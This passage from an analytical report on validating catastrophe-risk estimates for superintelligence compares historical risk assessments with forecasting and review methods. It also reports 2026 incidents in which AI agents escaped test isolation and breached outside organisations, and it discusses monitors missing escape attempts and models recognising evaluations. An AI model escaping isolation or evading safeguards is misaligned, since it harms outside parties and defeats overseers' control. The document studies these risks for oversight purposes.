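LA-602 came from the same laboratory and dealt with similar physics, but it answered an easier kind of question. It only had to show that losses would exceed gains, so it could exaggerate the danger at each uncertain step. The designers of Castle Bravo couldn't do this because they needed an accurate prediction of the yield, and their most likely value was too low by a factor of 2.5. If LA-602 had used best guesses, an error of that size would have exceeded a safety factor of 1.6.

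A developer could copy the cautious method by assuming the worst about whatever it doesn't know. But for a superintelligence, the worst case might be a system that defeats every safeguard, and the calculation would then show no margin of safety.

### The Reactor Safety Study, 1975

The Reactor Safety Study, also called WASH-1400, put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. A team under Norman Rasmussen of MIT used fault trees and event trees to analyse two American plants, based on failure rates for pumps, valves and other parts.

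The NRC then asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. In 1978 the group praised the method and recommended using it more widely. The reviewers could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but they were "certain that the error bands are understated".

Part of the trouble was how the study treated common causes. Two parts that each fail 1 time in 100 could fail together anywhere from 1 time in 10,000 (if they are independent) to 1 time in 100 (if neither ever fails without the other). Where Rasmussen's team did not know how closely two failures were linked, it sometimes took the geometric mean of the two extremes, here 1 in 1,000. The Lewis group objected that this had no real justification. The rule gives a definite number even when the link is unknown, and later calculations in the tree use that number as if someone had measured it.

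In January 1979 the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary of the 1975 Reactor Safety Study. Two months later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

Since then a reactor at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011 have also melted. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so five melted cores give a rate of about 1 in 4,000 reactor-years, five times the study's figure. The three at Fukushima melted because one tsunami knocked out their power supplies, so they can also be counted as a single accident. That makes three accidents, or about 1 in 7,000 reactor-years. If the study's rate were right, the chance of three or more accidents would have been about 8%.

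This comparison is a little unfair, because Rasmussen's team studied American reactors and the Chernobyl reactor had a very different design. The United States has had one such accident in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. At a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one was about 22%, so the American record doesn't show that the figure was wrong. But fuel also melted in a few smaller accidents, including two at Saint-Laurent in France, and counting those would give a higher rate.

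Even after half a century of operation, nobody can say whether the study's estimate for American plants was several times too high or too low, though it seems to have been roughly the right size. The study was useful whether or not its total was accurate, because Rasmussen's team found that small leaks and operators' mistakes mattered more than the huge pipe break that designers had concentrated on. The accident at Three Mile Island involved both.

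### The Space Shuttle

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the investigating commission, asked people at NASA how likely the loss of a shuttle was. In his appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that estimates ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among management. He pointed out that management's figure implied NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

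Feynman also looked at how people had reached these numbers. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. He thought special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not down to 1 in 1,000. NASA instead reasoned in one document that because the shuttle carried people, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant the chance was close to 1 or ought to be.

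Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, describes the 1 in 100,000 figure as the risk NASA's managers said they aimed for. If so, people came to treat a target as an estimate, as happened with Compton's supposed limit in later accounts of Trinity. A developer's estimate of one in a million could also start as a target, particularly if a regulator had announced in advance that it would accept no higher risk.

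Engineers disagreed about how likely the shuttle's main engines were to fail. Feynman reported that engineers at the manufacturer, who had the most to lose from a high estimate, put the probability at 1 in 10,000. Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre put it at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant put it at 1 or 2 in 100.

*Challenger* was lost because cold weather stiffened the O-rings, rubber seals in its booster rockets. Some seals had come back from earlier flights partly burned through. On one flight the damage went a third of the way through a seal, which NASA described as a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the seals were never meant to burn, so the damage showed that nobody understood what was happening. LA-602 calculated both of the quantities compared in its safety factor, but NASA's factor only described how much worse the damage could have been.

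Price recounts that Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned his managers six months before the launch of a possible catastrophe. The day before the launch, he and his colleagues argued for a delay. Thiokol at first agreed, but its managers overruled the engineers after NASA officials objected.

In 2011 NASA analysts reassessed the shuttle programme's risk using what they had since learned. They put the risk at about 1 in 10 per flight for the earliest flights, ten times even the engineers' figure, and about 1 in 90 for the last ones. If the risk had stayed at 1 in 10, the shuttle would still have had about an 8% chance of completing the 24 flights before *Challenger* that had looked like growing proof of safety.

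NASA lost two shuttles in 135 missions, most recently *Columbia* in 2003. The chance of losing at least two would be about 39% if the risk per mission were 1 in 100, and about one in a million if it were 1 in 100,000.

### The isolation failures of 2026

Developers often test dangerous AI abilities inside an isolated computer system, assuming that nothing the AI does there can affect anyone outside. In 2026 that assumption proved wrong at more than one company. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations in tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In September, after OpenAI had tightened its controls, one of its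 agents reached an outside service during training (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026).

Neither company appears to have published a probability that its isolation would fail, so there is no estimate to compare with the outcome. None of these incidents came close to a catastrophe, and the chance of one can't be calculated from them. They do show how a risk calculation can leave out an assumption. The chance that a test harms outsiders is the chance that the isolation fails multiplied by the chance that the system then does harm. An assessor who takes isolation for granted sets the first factor to zero, so the estimated risk is zero however carefully they estimate the second.

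A regulator reading a developer's application would want a list of everything the developer treats as certain. The fact that isolation held for weaker systems is a poor reason to be certain it would hold for a superintelligence, which would be much better at finding the gaps.

### Recombinant DNA, a danger that did not appear

In all the cases after Trinity, risk assessors seem to have been too optimistic. In the 1970s, however, biologists were too pessimistic about recombinant DNA, a new technique for joining DNA from different species. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and spread cancer.

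In 1974 Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked their colleagues to pause the most worrying experiments. About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could go on under precautions. They could not calculate the risk, so they matched the precautions to their best judgement of the danger. Riskier experiments required more secure facilities and weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued similar rules in 1976.

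A group at the NIH then tested the fear directly, in experiments published in 1979. They put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. The mice did not become infected, although the virus itself infects them easily. The NIH relaxed its rules over the following years, and nobody has traced a disease outbreak to the organisms that had caused the alarm.

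The precautions probably reduced whatever risk there was, but the feared epidemics still did not come when the work later spread to thousands of laboratories under much looser rules. Most of these experiments were almost certainly less dangerous than people first feared.

Biologists could find this out with little risk to people because they could test one gene in one weakened bacterium, with mice as the possible victims, and loosen the rules a step at a time. For fears about superintelligence to fade in the same way, researchers would need an equivalent of the mouse experiment, in which the dangerous event could happen in full without hurting people.

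### Can the record supply a rate?

People remember Castle Bravo and *Challenger* because they went wrong. Few people write histories of new bridges and chemical plants whose risk assessments were sound, so a list of well-known cases greatly exaggerates how often assessments fail. Suppose experts have assessed 1,000 new technologies and made a serious mistake in 2% of them. If half of the 20 mistaken assessments and 1% of the 980 sound ones become famous, there will be about ten famous cases of each kind. A historian who counted them would conclude that half of all assessments fail, which is 25 times the true rate.

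Other biases have the opposite effect, because they leave mistakes off the list. A flawed argument often does no harm, as with the gaps in the early safety arguments for particle colliders, so people may never discover the flaw. Observer selection also excludes any mistake that killed everyone, since nobody would be left to record it.

The sample is also tiny. Of the four engineering cases, the Trinity calculation held up, while the Castle Bravo yield prediction and shuttle management's figure clearly failed. WASH-1400 counts as a success if judged by the rough size of its estimate, but as a failure if judged by its stated uncertainty. Even if these four cases were a random sample, two failures would give a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate of about 7% to 93%.

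Even a better sample would consist of bombs, reactors and rockets. Their designers knew the physical laws that governed them and could measure many of the parts, and none of these machines could act to undermine the argument that it was safe. The failure rate for superintelligence is probably higher, but the record doesn't show by how much.

The record is more useful as evidence against very low rates of argument failure. With a 10% prior estimate, the developer's figure of one in a million required a chance of argument failure below 1 in 100,000. If assessments in general were that reliable, we would expect two failures in about 200,000 assessments. Experts are unlikely to have made that many serious assessments of untried and dangerous technologies. This reasoning holds even though failures are more famous than successes, because it depends only on the failures having happened. A failure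 rate of 1 in 1,000 would require only about 2,000 assessments, which is more plausible, and a rate of 5% would require only 40. The record therefore doesn't confirm the regulator's guess of 5%, but a developer who claims 1 in 100,000 has to explain why its argument is so much more reliable than those of earlier experts.

| Case | Estimate or assumption | Method | What happened | Where the error lay |
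|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity, 1945 | The air would not ignite; no probability calculated | Compared energy gains with losses, assuming the worst | No ignition | None found that mattered; "three in a million" was a limit reported in 1959 |
| Castle Bravo, 1954 | 4 to 8 megatons | Calculated yield from the expected reactions | 15 megatons | Model left out the lithium-7 reaction |
| WASH-1400, 1975 | Core melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years | Fault trees and event trees | Five melted cores in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide | Understated uncertainty; weak treatment of common causes |
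| Space Shuttle, management | Loss of 1 flight in 100,000 | Apparently a target | 2 losses in 135 missions | Confused a goal with an estimate; discounted warnings |
| Space Shuttle, engineers | Loss of about 1 flight in 100 | Judgement and experience with rockets | 2 losses in 135 missions | Close overall, but probably too low for the first flights |
| Recombinant DNA, 1975 | Possible epidemics; no probability calculated | Expert judgement | No known outbreak | Overestimated the danger of most experiments |
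| AI test systems, 2026 | Isolation would hold | Assumed | Systems reached outside networks | Treated a safeguard as certain |

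## What could validate the estimate

The usual way to check a forecast is to wait for the outcome. This works badly for a low probability of catastrophe, because the most likely outcome is no catastrophe whichever low estimate is right.

Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance of catastrophe by a certain date, another gives 0.1%, and the date passes safely. The first gave safety a 99% chance and the second gave it 99.9%, so the safe outcome favours the lower estimate by a factor of 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. A regulator who began with equal trust in both forecasters would now put 50.2% on the lower estimate. If the first forecaster had said 90% instead, the factor would be about 10, and the regulator would put 91% on the lower estimate. Survival can discredit forecasters who were nearly sure of disaster, but it barely helps the regulator choose between low estimates. Between 0.1% and the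 developer's one in a million, the factor is only 1.001.

Repeated trials would provide evidence slowly, since favouring an estimate of 0.1% over one of 1% by a factor of 20 would take about 330 independent trials without a catastrophe. A single catastrophe would be much more informative, favouring the 1% estimate by a factor of 10, but it might leave nobody to record the result. High estimates can also go untested, because if a regulator refuses permission on the basis of one, nobody finds out whether it was right.

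Jackson and colleagues describe the same problem in their account of the 2026 workshop on AI risk modelling. Nobody can show that a risk model is valid without outcomes to compare it with, and the purpose of the model is to prevent those outcomes. Analysts can check a model of flood risk against flood records, but there is no record of AI catastrophes, and few of the near misses are well documented. The workshop's participants considered validation one of the least developed parts of the field and did not agree on a standard. Analysts are left with indirect checks, each of which tests something other than the estimate itself.

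### The forecasters' record

A regulator who can't check an estimate might check the people who made it. The 2022 tournament that asked about extinction by 2100 had 172 questions in all, and by mid-2025 the answers to 38 were known. They covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

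| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

AI progress surprised both groups, but it surprised the superforecasters more. If the four questions were independent, the results would favour the experts by a factor of about 65. The questions are far from independent, because faster progress in AI as a whole affects the outcomes of all four.

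The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, so their better results on AI may partly reflect a general expectation of fast change, as well as knowledge of the subject.

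Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both experts and superforecasters did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which is a good reason to use a panel instead of a single expert.

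The success of the no-change rule shows that a short track record can be misleading. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events, which did not occur, or quantities that change slowly. Someone who always predicted no change would also do well on questions about catastrophe until one occurred.

The correlations between short-term accuracy and views of long-term risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so the scores don't help a regulator choose between high and low estimates. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts put the probability at 9% and the superforecasters at 1%. The answer will mainly test who understands the pace of AI progress.

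### Predictions that come due sooner

A model of how a catastrophe would happen also predicts earlier events. Checking whether those events happen can distinguish between two low estimates much faster than observing that no catastrophe has occurred. Suppose two analysts agree that a catastrophe would have to begin with a serious incident, in which an AI system escapes its developer's control, and that 2% of such incidents would grow into a catastrophe. If one analyst gives an incident a 50% chance in the next five years and the other gives it 5%, their estimates of the total risk are 1% and 0.1%.

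An incident that people contain would favor the worried analyst by a factor of 10, and five years without an incident would favor the calmer analyst by 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. Either result is far more informative than survival alone, which gives a factor of 1.009. But both analysts assume the same 2% chance that an incident ends in catastrophe, so comparing their predictions doesn't test that figure. If the correct figure were 50%, both totals would be 25 times too low, and the first incident would still have an even chance of ending harmlessly.

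SaferAI's models of cyberattacks produce predictions that people could check in this way. One model implies that "double extortion", in which criminals encrypt a victim's files and also threaten to publish them, would rise substantially once AI systems can do nearly all the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark called BountyBench. Murray and colleagues expect the rise to be large enough for companies that track attacks to notice. But it would be hard to attribute the rise to a particular level of AI ability, because AI systems and criminal methods both change quickly.

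Controlled experiments avoid much of that problem. In an uplift study, researchers compare how well people do a task with and without help from an AI model. Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions before such studies begin. Jackson and colleagues recommend the same kind of experiment as "partial validation", which tests one component of a risk model when nobody can test the whole. They advise comparing the results with the risk model's estimates before adding the results to the model, because an analyst can't confirm an estimate with a result already used to set it.

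*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) proposes regular forecasting tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away. (Language models drafted most of this RAND report under the direction of human researchers.) The organisers would track the accuracy of different kinds of forecaster and look for milestones that predict later developments. The report also recommends that independent researchers rebuild influential forecasting models, test how much the results depend on each assumption, and construct scenarios in which the predictions fail.

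There is some evidence that people learn from this kind of feedback. Between 2021 and 2023 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores. According to Sarma and colleagues, AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress at first. By the second year the AI experts were better calibrated, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress.

These proposals mainly concern when AI will reach certain abilities, not how dangerous it will be. Even for timing, Sarma and colleagues caution that someone who is well calibrated on precise short-term questions may be poorly calibrated on vague long-term ones. They regard converting accuracy on the first kind of question into weights for the second as an open problem. Accurate predictions of milestones would give the regulator more confidence in a forecast of next year's systems, but the developer would still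 need a separate reason to extend that confidence to a superintelligence.

### Separate teams, one system

In the 1980s the European Commission's Joint Research Centre at Ispra, Italy, tested risk analysis by giving several teams the same problem. *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis* describes one exercise, in which ten teams analysed the auxiliary feedwater system, a backup water supply that carries heat away from the reactor, at the Grohnde nuclear plant in Germany. The teams had to identify failures that were not independent, model them and estimate their probabilities.

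*Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (Poucet, 1991) reviews four such exercises, which covered system reliability, common-cause failures, human error and the sequence of events in an accident. Fifteen teams from eleven countries took part in the human error exercise, including teams from industry, power companies and licensing bodies, according to *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability in the human factors reliability benchmark exercise* (Poucet, 1988).

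Every team in such an exercise studies the same system, so differences between their answers come from the analysts and their methods. The spread therefore sets a minimum for the largest error. If the highest answer is 100 times the lowest, at least one team must be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

Agreement among estimates doesn't limit how wrong they can be. If ten teams used the Reactor Safety Study's rule for failures when the link between them is unknown, they would get the same figure, and it could still be wrong by a factor of ten.

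The Joint Research Centre wanted to measure the uncertainty in such analyses, and it wanted the exercises to lead eventually to consensus procedures. A common procedure makes analyses easier to compare, but agreement between teams becomes less informative because teams that follow the same steps tend to make the same mistakes.

Jackson and colleagues value agreement between risk models most when the models rest on different assumptions. If the results diverge, comparing them can show which assumption matters most. They add that two models may give different estimates of total damage and still rank safeguards in the same order. The ranking would help a developer decide which safeguard to build first, but a regulator with a fixed limit needs the total.

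Murray and colleagues acknowledge that two methods can agree and both be wrong. When they compared a language model's estimates with those of two groups of human experts, the model closely matched one group, but that match cannot show which group was right. Jackson and colleagues also consider it circular to use language models to estimate the risk from systems like themselves, particularly if more capable models begin to recognise when they are taking part in an assessment.

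A regulator could run its own version of the Ispra exercise by giving the developer's evidence to several teams working separately. None of the teams should have worked on the application, since the workshop's participants thought that an organisation should not audit a developer to which it also provides services. If one competent team estimated 1 in 1,000, the developer would have to explain the thousandfold difference before anyone could treat one in a million as established. If every team estimated one in a million, the regulator would know that careful people reach that figure from the evidence, but would still have to examine the assumptions the teams shared.

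### Planted errors

Reviewers can endorse an estimate without examining it closely. SaferAI tested for this by planting errors in one of its risk models, which described a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business. Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities that a cybersecurity expert was to review, rewrote the reasons to match, and told him in advance that the scenario might contain false values.

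| Step in the attack | Original | Falsified | Reviewer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run malicious code on the victim's computers | 50% | 85% | Probably "a little high"; suggested 60% |
| Gain administrator-level control | 70% | 90% | Also a little high |
| Collect files to use for extortion | 90% | 25% | Did not expect this step to be much of an obstacle |

The reviewer objected to all three false values, and his comments put him closer to the original ones. He was evidently reading each step. A check of the total might not have revealed the errors, because two raised the result and the third lowered it, giving a product of about 19% instead of about 32%. Murray and colleagues conclude that their review process works as planned, at least for cyberattacks.

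One reviewer and three errors are too few to show how reliable the process is. A reviewer who catches only 37% of errors would catch all three about 5% of the time. Murray and colleagues also do not report what the reviewer thought of the nine genuine estimates, so his false alarm rate is unknown. If he had objected to six of the twelve estimates at random, he would have had about a 9% chance of including all three false ones. A reviewer who expects planted errors probably also reads more suspiciously than one who doesn't.

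A larger version could estimate how many mistakes reviewers miss. Suppose a regulator's staff plant 20 errors in a copy of the developer's application, and the reviewers find 16 of them and 8 genuine ones. If genuine errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewers have found about 80% of the genuine errors, so about two remain. This would give the regulator some evidence about the chance of argument failure, which it could otherwise only guess.

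The staff could also delete a branch from the developer's fault tree to see whether anyone noticed. But people can plant only the mistakes they can think of. The designers of Castle Bravo could not have tested their reviewers by leaving out the lithium-7 reaction, because they did not know it mattered.

SaferAI's reviewer could compare the false values with what he knew of real ransomware attacks. A reviewer of an estimate for a superintelligence would have no real cases to compare it with. An objection would show that the estimate differed from what the reviewer already believed, and either could be wrong.

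### Paying forecasters to predict each other

The 2022 tournament paid people bonuses for predicting one another's long-range forecasts, which is a form of reciprocal scoring. In a simple version, the organisers divide the forecasters into two groups that cannot communicate. Each person's penalty is the square of the distance between their answer and the other group's median. If that median is 2%, an answer of 3% gets a penalty of 1, and an answer of 10% gets a penalty of 64.

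This can reward honest work because forecasters who can't communicate need something to coordinate on, and the evidence is an obvious choice. A forecaster who expects the other group to be careful and well informed does best by being careful too. The organisers can also pay everyone within weeks, while the forecasters still remember their reasoning.

However, the penalty depends entirely on agreement between the groups. If both settle on 1%, everybody does well whether the true probability is one in a million or 50%. They may also coordinate on something other than the evidence, such as the result of a famous survey, because repeating that number is the best strategy for anyone who expects the others to repeat it.

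Reciprocal scoring also penalises people for using knowledge that others lack. If only one physicist had noticed the gap in the cosmic-ray argument for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, that physicist would have scored best by ignoring it, since nobody else's estimate reflected it. The tournament's separate reward for persuasive explanations partly corrects for this, because a participant with a new argument could gain by sharing it.

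Organisers can test the method on questions whose answers become known, by checking whether people who predict others' answers well also predict events well. A good result would support using the method where forecasters share evidence and have some experience of being wrong, but they have little of either for a superintelligence. The regulator would learn what informed people expect other informed people to say. This helps expose an applicant whose estimate is far from everyone else's, but it does not show that everyone else is right.

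### Which parts of an estimate can be checked

Some checks need no outside data. Jackson and colleagues suggest sensitivity analysis, in which an analyst varies each input to see how much the result changes. In the earlier example of a model that copies itself out of a data centre, doubling the chance of an attempt doubles the total risk, while doubling the rate at which a working monitor misses attempts raises the total by only a third. An error in the chance of an attempt would therefore distort the result more, so the regulator should examine that number first.

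The workshop also discussed whether the ranking of the inputs by importance stays the same when different experts supply the numbers. A stable ranking suggests that the risk model is coherent, though a coherent model can still be wrong. Neither test can detect an event that the analyst left out, because an omitted event has no number to vary.

Keeping track of assumptions is more practical than validating the whole estimate. The developer would list each assumption with its evidence and a level of confidence, and reviewers would watch for news that contradicted one. Most of the workshop's participants wanted updates whenever such news appeared, not only on a fixed schedule. For example, after AI agents got out of their test environments in 2026, reviewers should have revisited every estimate that assumed isolation would hold.

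Participants also warned that risk models cover only some of the possible scenarios, so many of their totals are in effect lower bounds. A lower bound may be enough for choosing between safeguards, but the regulator needs an upper bound to grant permission, and that depends on the scenarios nobody has modelled.

Suppose the developer reaches one in a million by multiplying three factors of 1 in 100: the chance that the system attempts something catastrophic, the chance that the safeguards miss the attempt, and the chance that an undetected attempt succeeds. Outsiders can repeat the multiplication and look for common causes that would make these events more likely to occur together. They can measure how often existing models make such attempts and how often the safeguards miss them, and they can check the developer's forecasts of both rates for each new model. Nobody can measure how often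 undetected attempts succeed without letting some of them run.

A regulator who counts only what outsiders have checked would replace that last factor with 1, which raises the total to 1 in 10,000. This figure still assumes that rates measured in weaker systems hold for a superintelligence. If the regulator does not accept that assumption, the other two factors also become 1, and the checks set no upper limit on the risk.

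## Deciding when the number cannot be validated

A regulator who can't put an upper limit on the risk still has to answer the application, and postponing is also a decision. People disagree about how much the decision should depend on an estimate that nobody can check.

### Whether an unchecked estimate should count

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base costly policies on such estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay for their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they examine the ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic and conclude that none of them works for human extinction caused by AI.

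Most risk estimates are based on a reference class, which is a set of past events of the same kind. An insurer can price a driver's policy from the accidents of similar drivers. People have proposed animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these can be used to estimate how likely anyone is to build a superintelligence or to lose control of it.

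A forecaster can also work from a theory, as astronomers do for asteroids. They can extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts to large ones, and use physics to estimate how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. But the risk from AI depends on technological progress and on how people govern it, and nobody has a comparable theory of either.

A forecaster's track record is weak evidence that their estimates of tiny risks are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower than that. They calculate that it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate tiny risks for a whole career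 without anyone noticing.

These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters predict different events, few of which are rare. If both predicted the same events, all with true probabilities below 1%, roughly 1,000 forecasts would be enough under the first scoring rule. But the objection still holds, because skill at predicting other rare events may not carry over to predictions about a superintelligence.

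Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation, and that this explanation can't rely on a controversial belief that reasonable people could reject. They accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, but they say nobody has justified the probabilities given for catastrophe from superintelligence.

The developer's estimate of one in a million has the same three defects. In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of evidence on people who want restrictions, because those people use high estimates to argue for restrictions. Here the ban is already in force, and the developer is using a low estimate to get it lifted. If the regulator disregards every unjustified number, the outcome depends on which side has to prove its case.

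Defenders of forecasting reply that people who refuse to state a probability still act on one. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which compares the probability of extinction with and without restrictions.

Written numbers also let other people check them for consistency. Suppose the developer gives a 1% chance that its system will escape, and says that 1 in 1,000 escapes would end in catastrophe. Those two figures imply a risk of at least 1 in 100,000, which contradicts the developer's claim of 1 in a million. Nobody could have found that contradiction if the developer had called all three risks "very small".

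But people can misread numbers as well as words. Narayanan and Kapoor mention Lina Khan, who as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the probability of catastrophe at only 15%. They would use that label only for an estimate about a thousand times lower.

Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay at AI Snake Oil, the newsletter's earlier name, objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or harmful. He agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that policies should do some good even if the risk is negligible, but thought the policies should also do some good if the risk is high.

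Another commenter, Malcolm Sharpe, pointed out that a policymaker needs to know how much a policy would change the risk. For an asteroid the baseline is doing nothing, but for AI the baseline is much harder to define, because companies make their systems more controllable as an ordinary part of building a useful product. The regulator similarly has to compare the risk of approval with the risk of refusal. If refusing permission leaves a 2% chance that somebody builds a dangerous system illegally, a 3% risk from approval adds only one percentage point.

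Price summarises the case for caution in the slogan "Big bang, low bar", which means that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it must be before people can safely ignore it. An emergency room accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Both set the burden of proof according to which mistake is worse. By this reasoning, someone who wants to dismiss a risk of extinction needs a much stronger argument than someone who wants others to take it seriously.

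Price suggests a comparison with commercial aviation, which has about three serious accidents a year among 100,000 flights a day, or roughly 1 in 10 million flights. He offers this rate as a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk to humanity. The developer's figure is ten times higher, so by this standard the regulator should refuse even if the figure is correct. However, Price does not say what would count as the equivalent of one flight for a superintelligence.

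Price also answers the objection that probabilities for AI are only expert guesses. Risk managers often have to work with imprecise and disputed probabilities, and doing nothing is one of the options they have to assess. A harder objection is that anyone could block any project by describing a sufficiently terrible outcome. Price concedes that this is reasonable in general, but thinks it doesn't apply to AI, because leading scientists have given probabilities that are far from tiny.

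### What a single probability leaves out

Part of the dispute arises because people use one number to express both how likely a catastrophe is and how much anyone knows about it. Lohn separates the two by writing an expert's view as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that there will be a catastrophe (C), certainty that there will not (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I.

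Lohn gives the example of a die with three hidden sides. For rolling a star, C is 1/6, N is 2/6 and the ignorance is 3/6. He calculates the probability as C/(C + N), which leaves out the ignorance and gives 1/3.

The first two rows of the table show the experts from Lohn's earlier example, who both put the risk at 25%. The third shows another view that someone might report as "25%". The last column uses a different conversion, which splits the ignorance evenly between catastrophe and safety.

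| [C, N, I] | Belief | Plausibility | C/(C + N) | Ignorance split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% | 49.9% |
| [0.25, 0, 0.75] | 25% | 100% | 100% | 62.5% |

The third expert has some evidence for catastrophe and none against it, and is reporting a Belief. Lohn's formula turns that view into certainty of catastrophe, which shows that a single number can badly misrepresent an expert who is mostly ignorant.

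The same problem affects very low estimates. A developer whose view was [0.000000001, 0.001, 0.998999999] could report a probability of one in a million, even though its evidence would leave catastrophe 99.9% plausible. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for the probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not.

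The answers might also show where experts disagree. Lohn gives an example in which a sceptic holds [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and a worried expert holds [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Their probabilities are 0.1% and 25%, but they have the same Belief in catastrophe and differ only about how much evidence there is for safety. The regulator would therefore learn most by asking the sceptic for that evidence.

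Combining experts' judgments is less straightforward because the result depends on how each expert treats the remaining probability. Suppose one expert assigns 15% to catastrophe and another assigns 20%, each using independent evidence. If both are ignorant about the rest, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%, and its Plausibility is 100%. If both assign the remainder to safety, they partly contradict each other, and the conflict is 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20, or 0.29.

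Analysts who use Yager's rule count this conflict as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Those who use Dempster's rule discard it and rescale the rest, which gives 4.2% for both. The combined Belief from the same two experts can therefore be anything from 3% to 32%, depending on what the experts meant and which rule the analyst chose.

Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give paradoxical results, and that experts who estimate Belief and Plausibility are still trying to quantify something unknowable. His method makes ignorance explicit, but a regulator has no better way to validate its three numbers than a single probability.

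### Using a range

A regulator could instead work with a probability interval, which contains every probability it can't reasonably rule out. For catastrophe, the interval might be 0.1% to 20%, which is close to the range between the sceptics' and the concerned experts' estimates after eight weeks of discussion.

One way to understand the interval is through bets. Imagine a ticket that pays $1 if there is a catastrophe, and assume the holder could still collect. Someone with this interval would buy the ticket for up to 0.1 cents and sell it for 20 cents or more. At any price in between, they would do neither. The interval does not make any value inside it, including the middle, more likely than another.

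Lohn warns that Belief and Plausibility don't always work as the two ends of such an interval when experts conflict. Dempster's rule combined estimates of 15% and 20% into 4.2%, which is lower than either.

New evidence shifts both ends of the interval. If a safety test result is ten times as likely for a safe system as for a catastrophic one, the interval drops to between 0.01% and 2.4%. To bring the upper end below one in a million, the regulator would need evidence 250,000 times as likely for a safe system as for a catastrophic one. If the regulator started with complete ignorance, an interval from 0% to 100%, no finite amount of evidence would narrow it, because a starting probability close enough to 0% or 100% would still be close to it afterwards.

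### Four rules for one interval

An interval does not by itself settle the application, so the regulator also needs a decision rule. Suppose it can approve now or wait a year while researchers improve the safeguards. Assume for illustration that a catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, a safe superintelligence would save 10 million lives a year, and each year of research would remove a twentieth of the risk.

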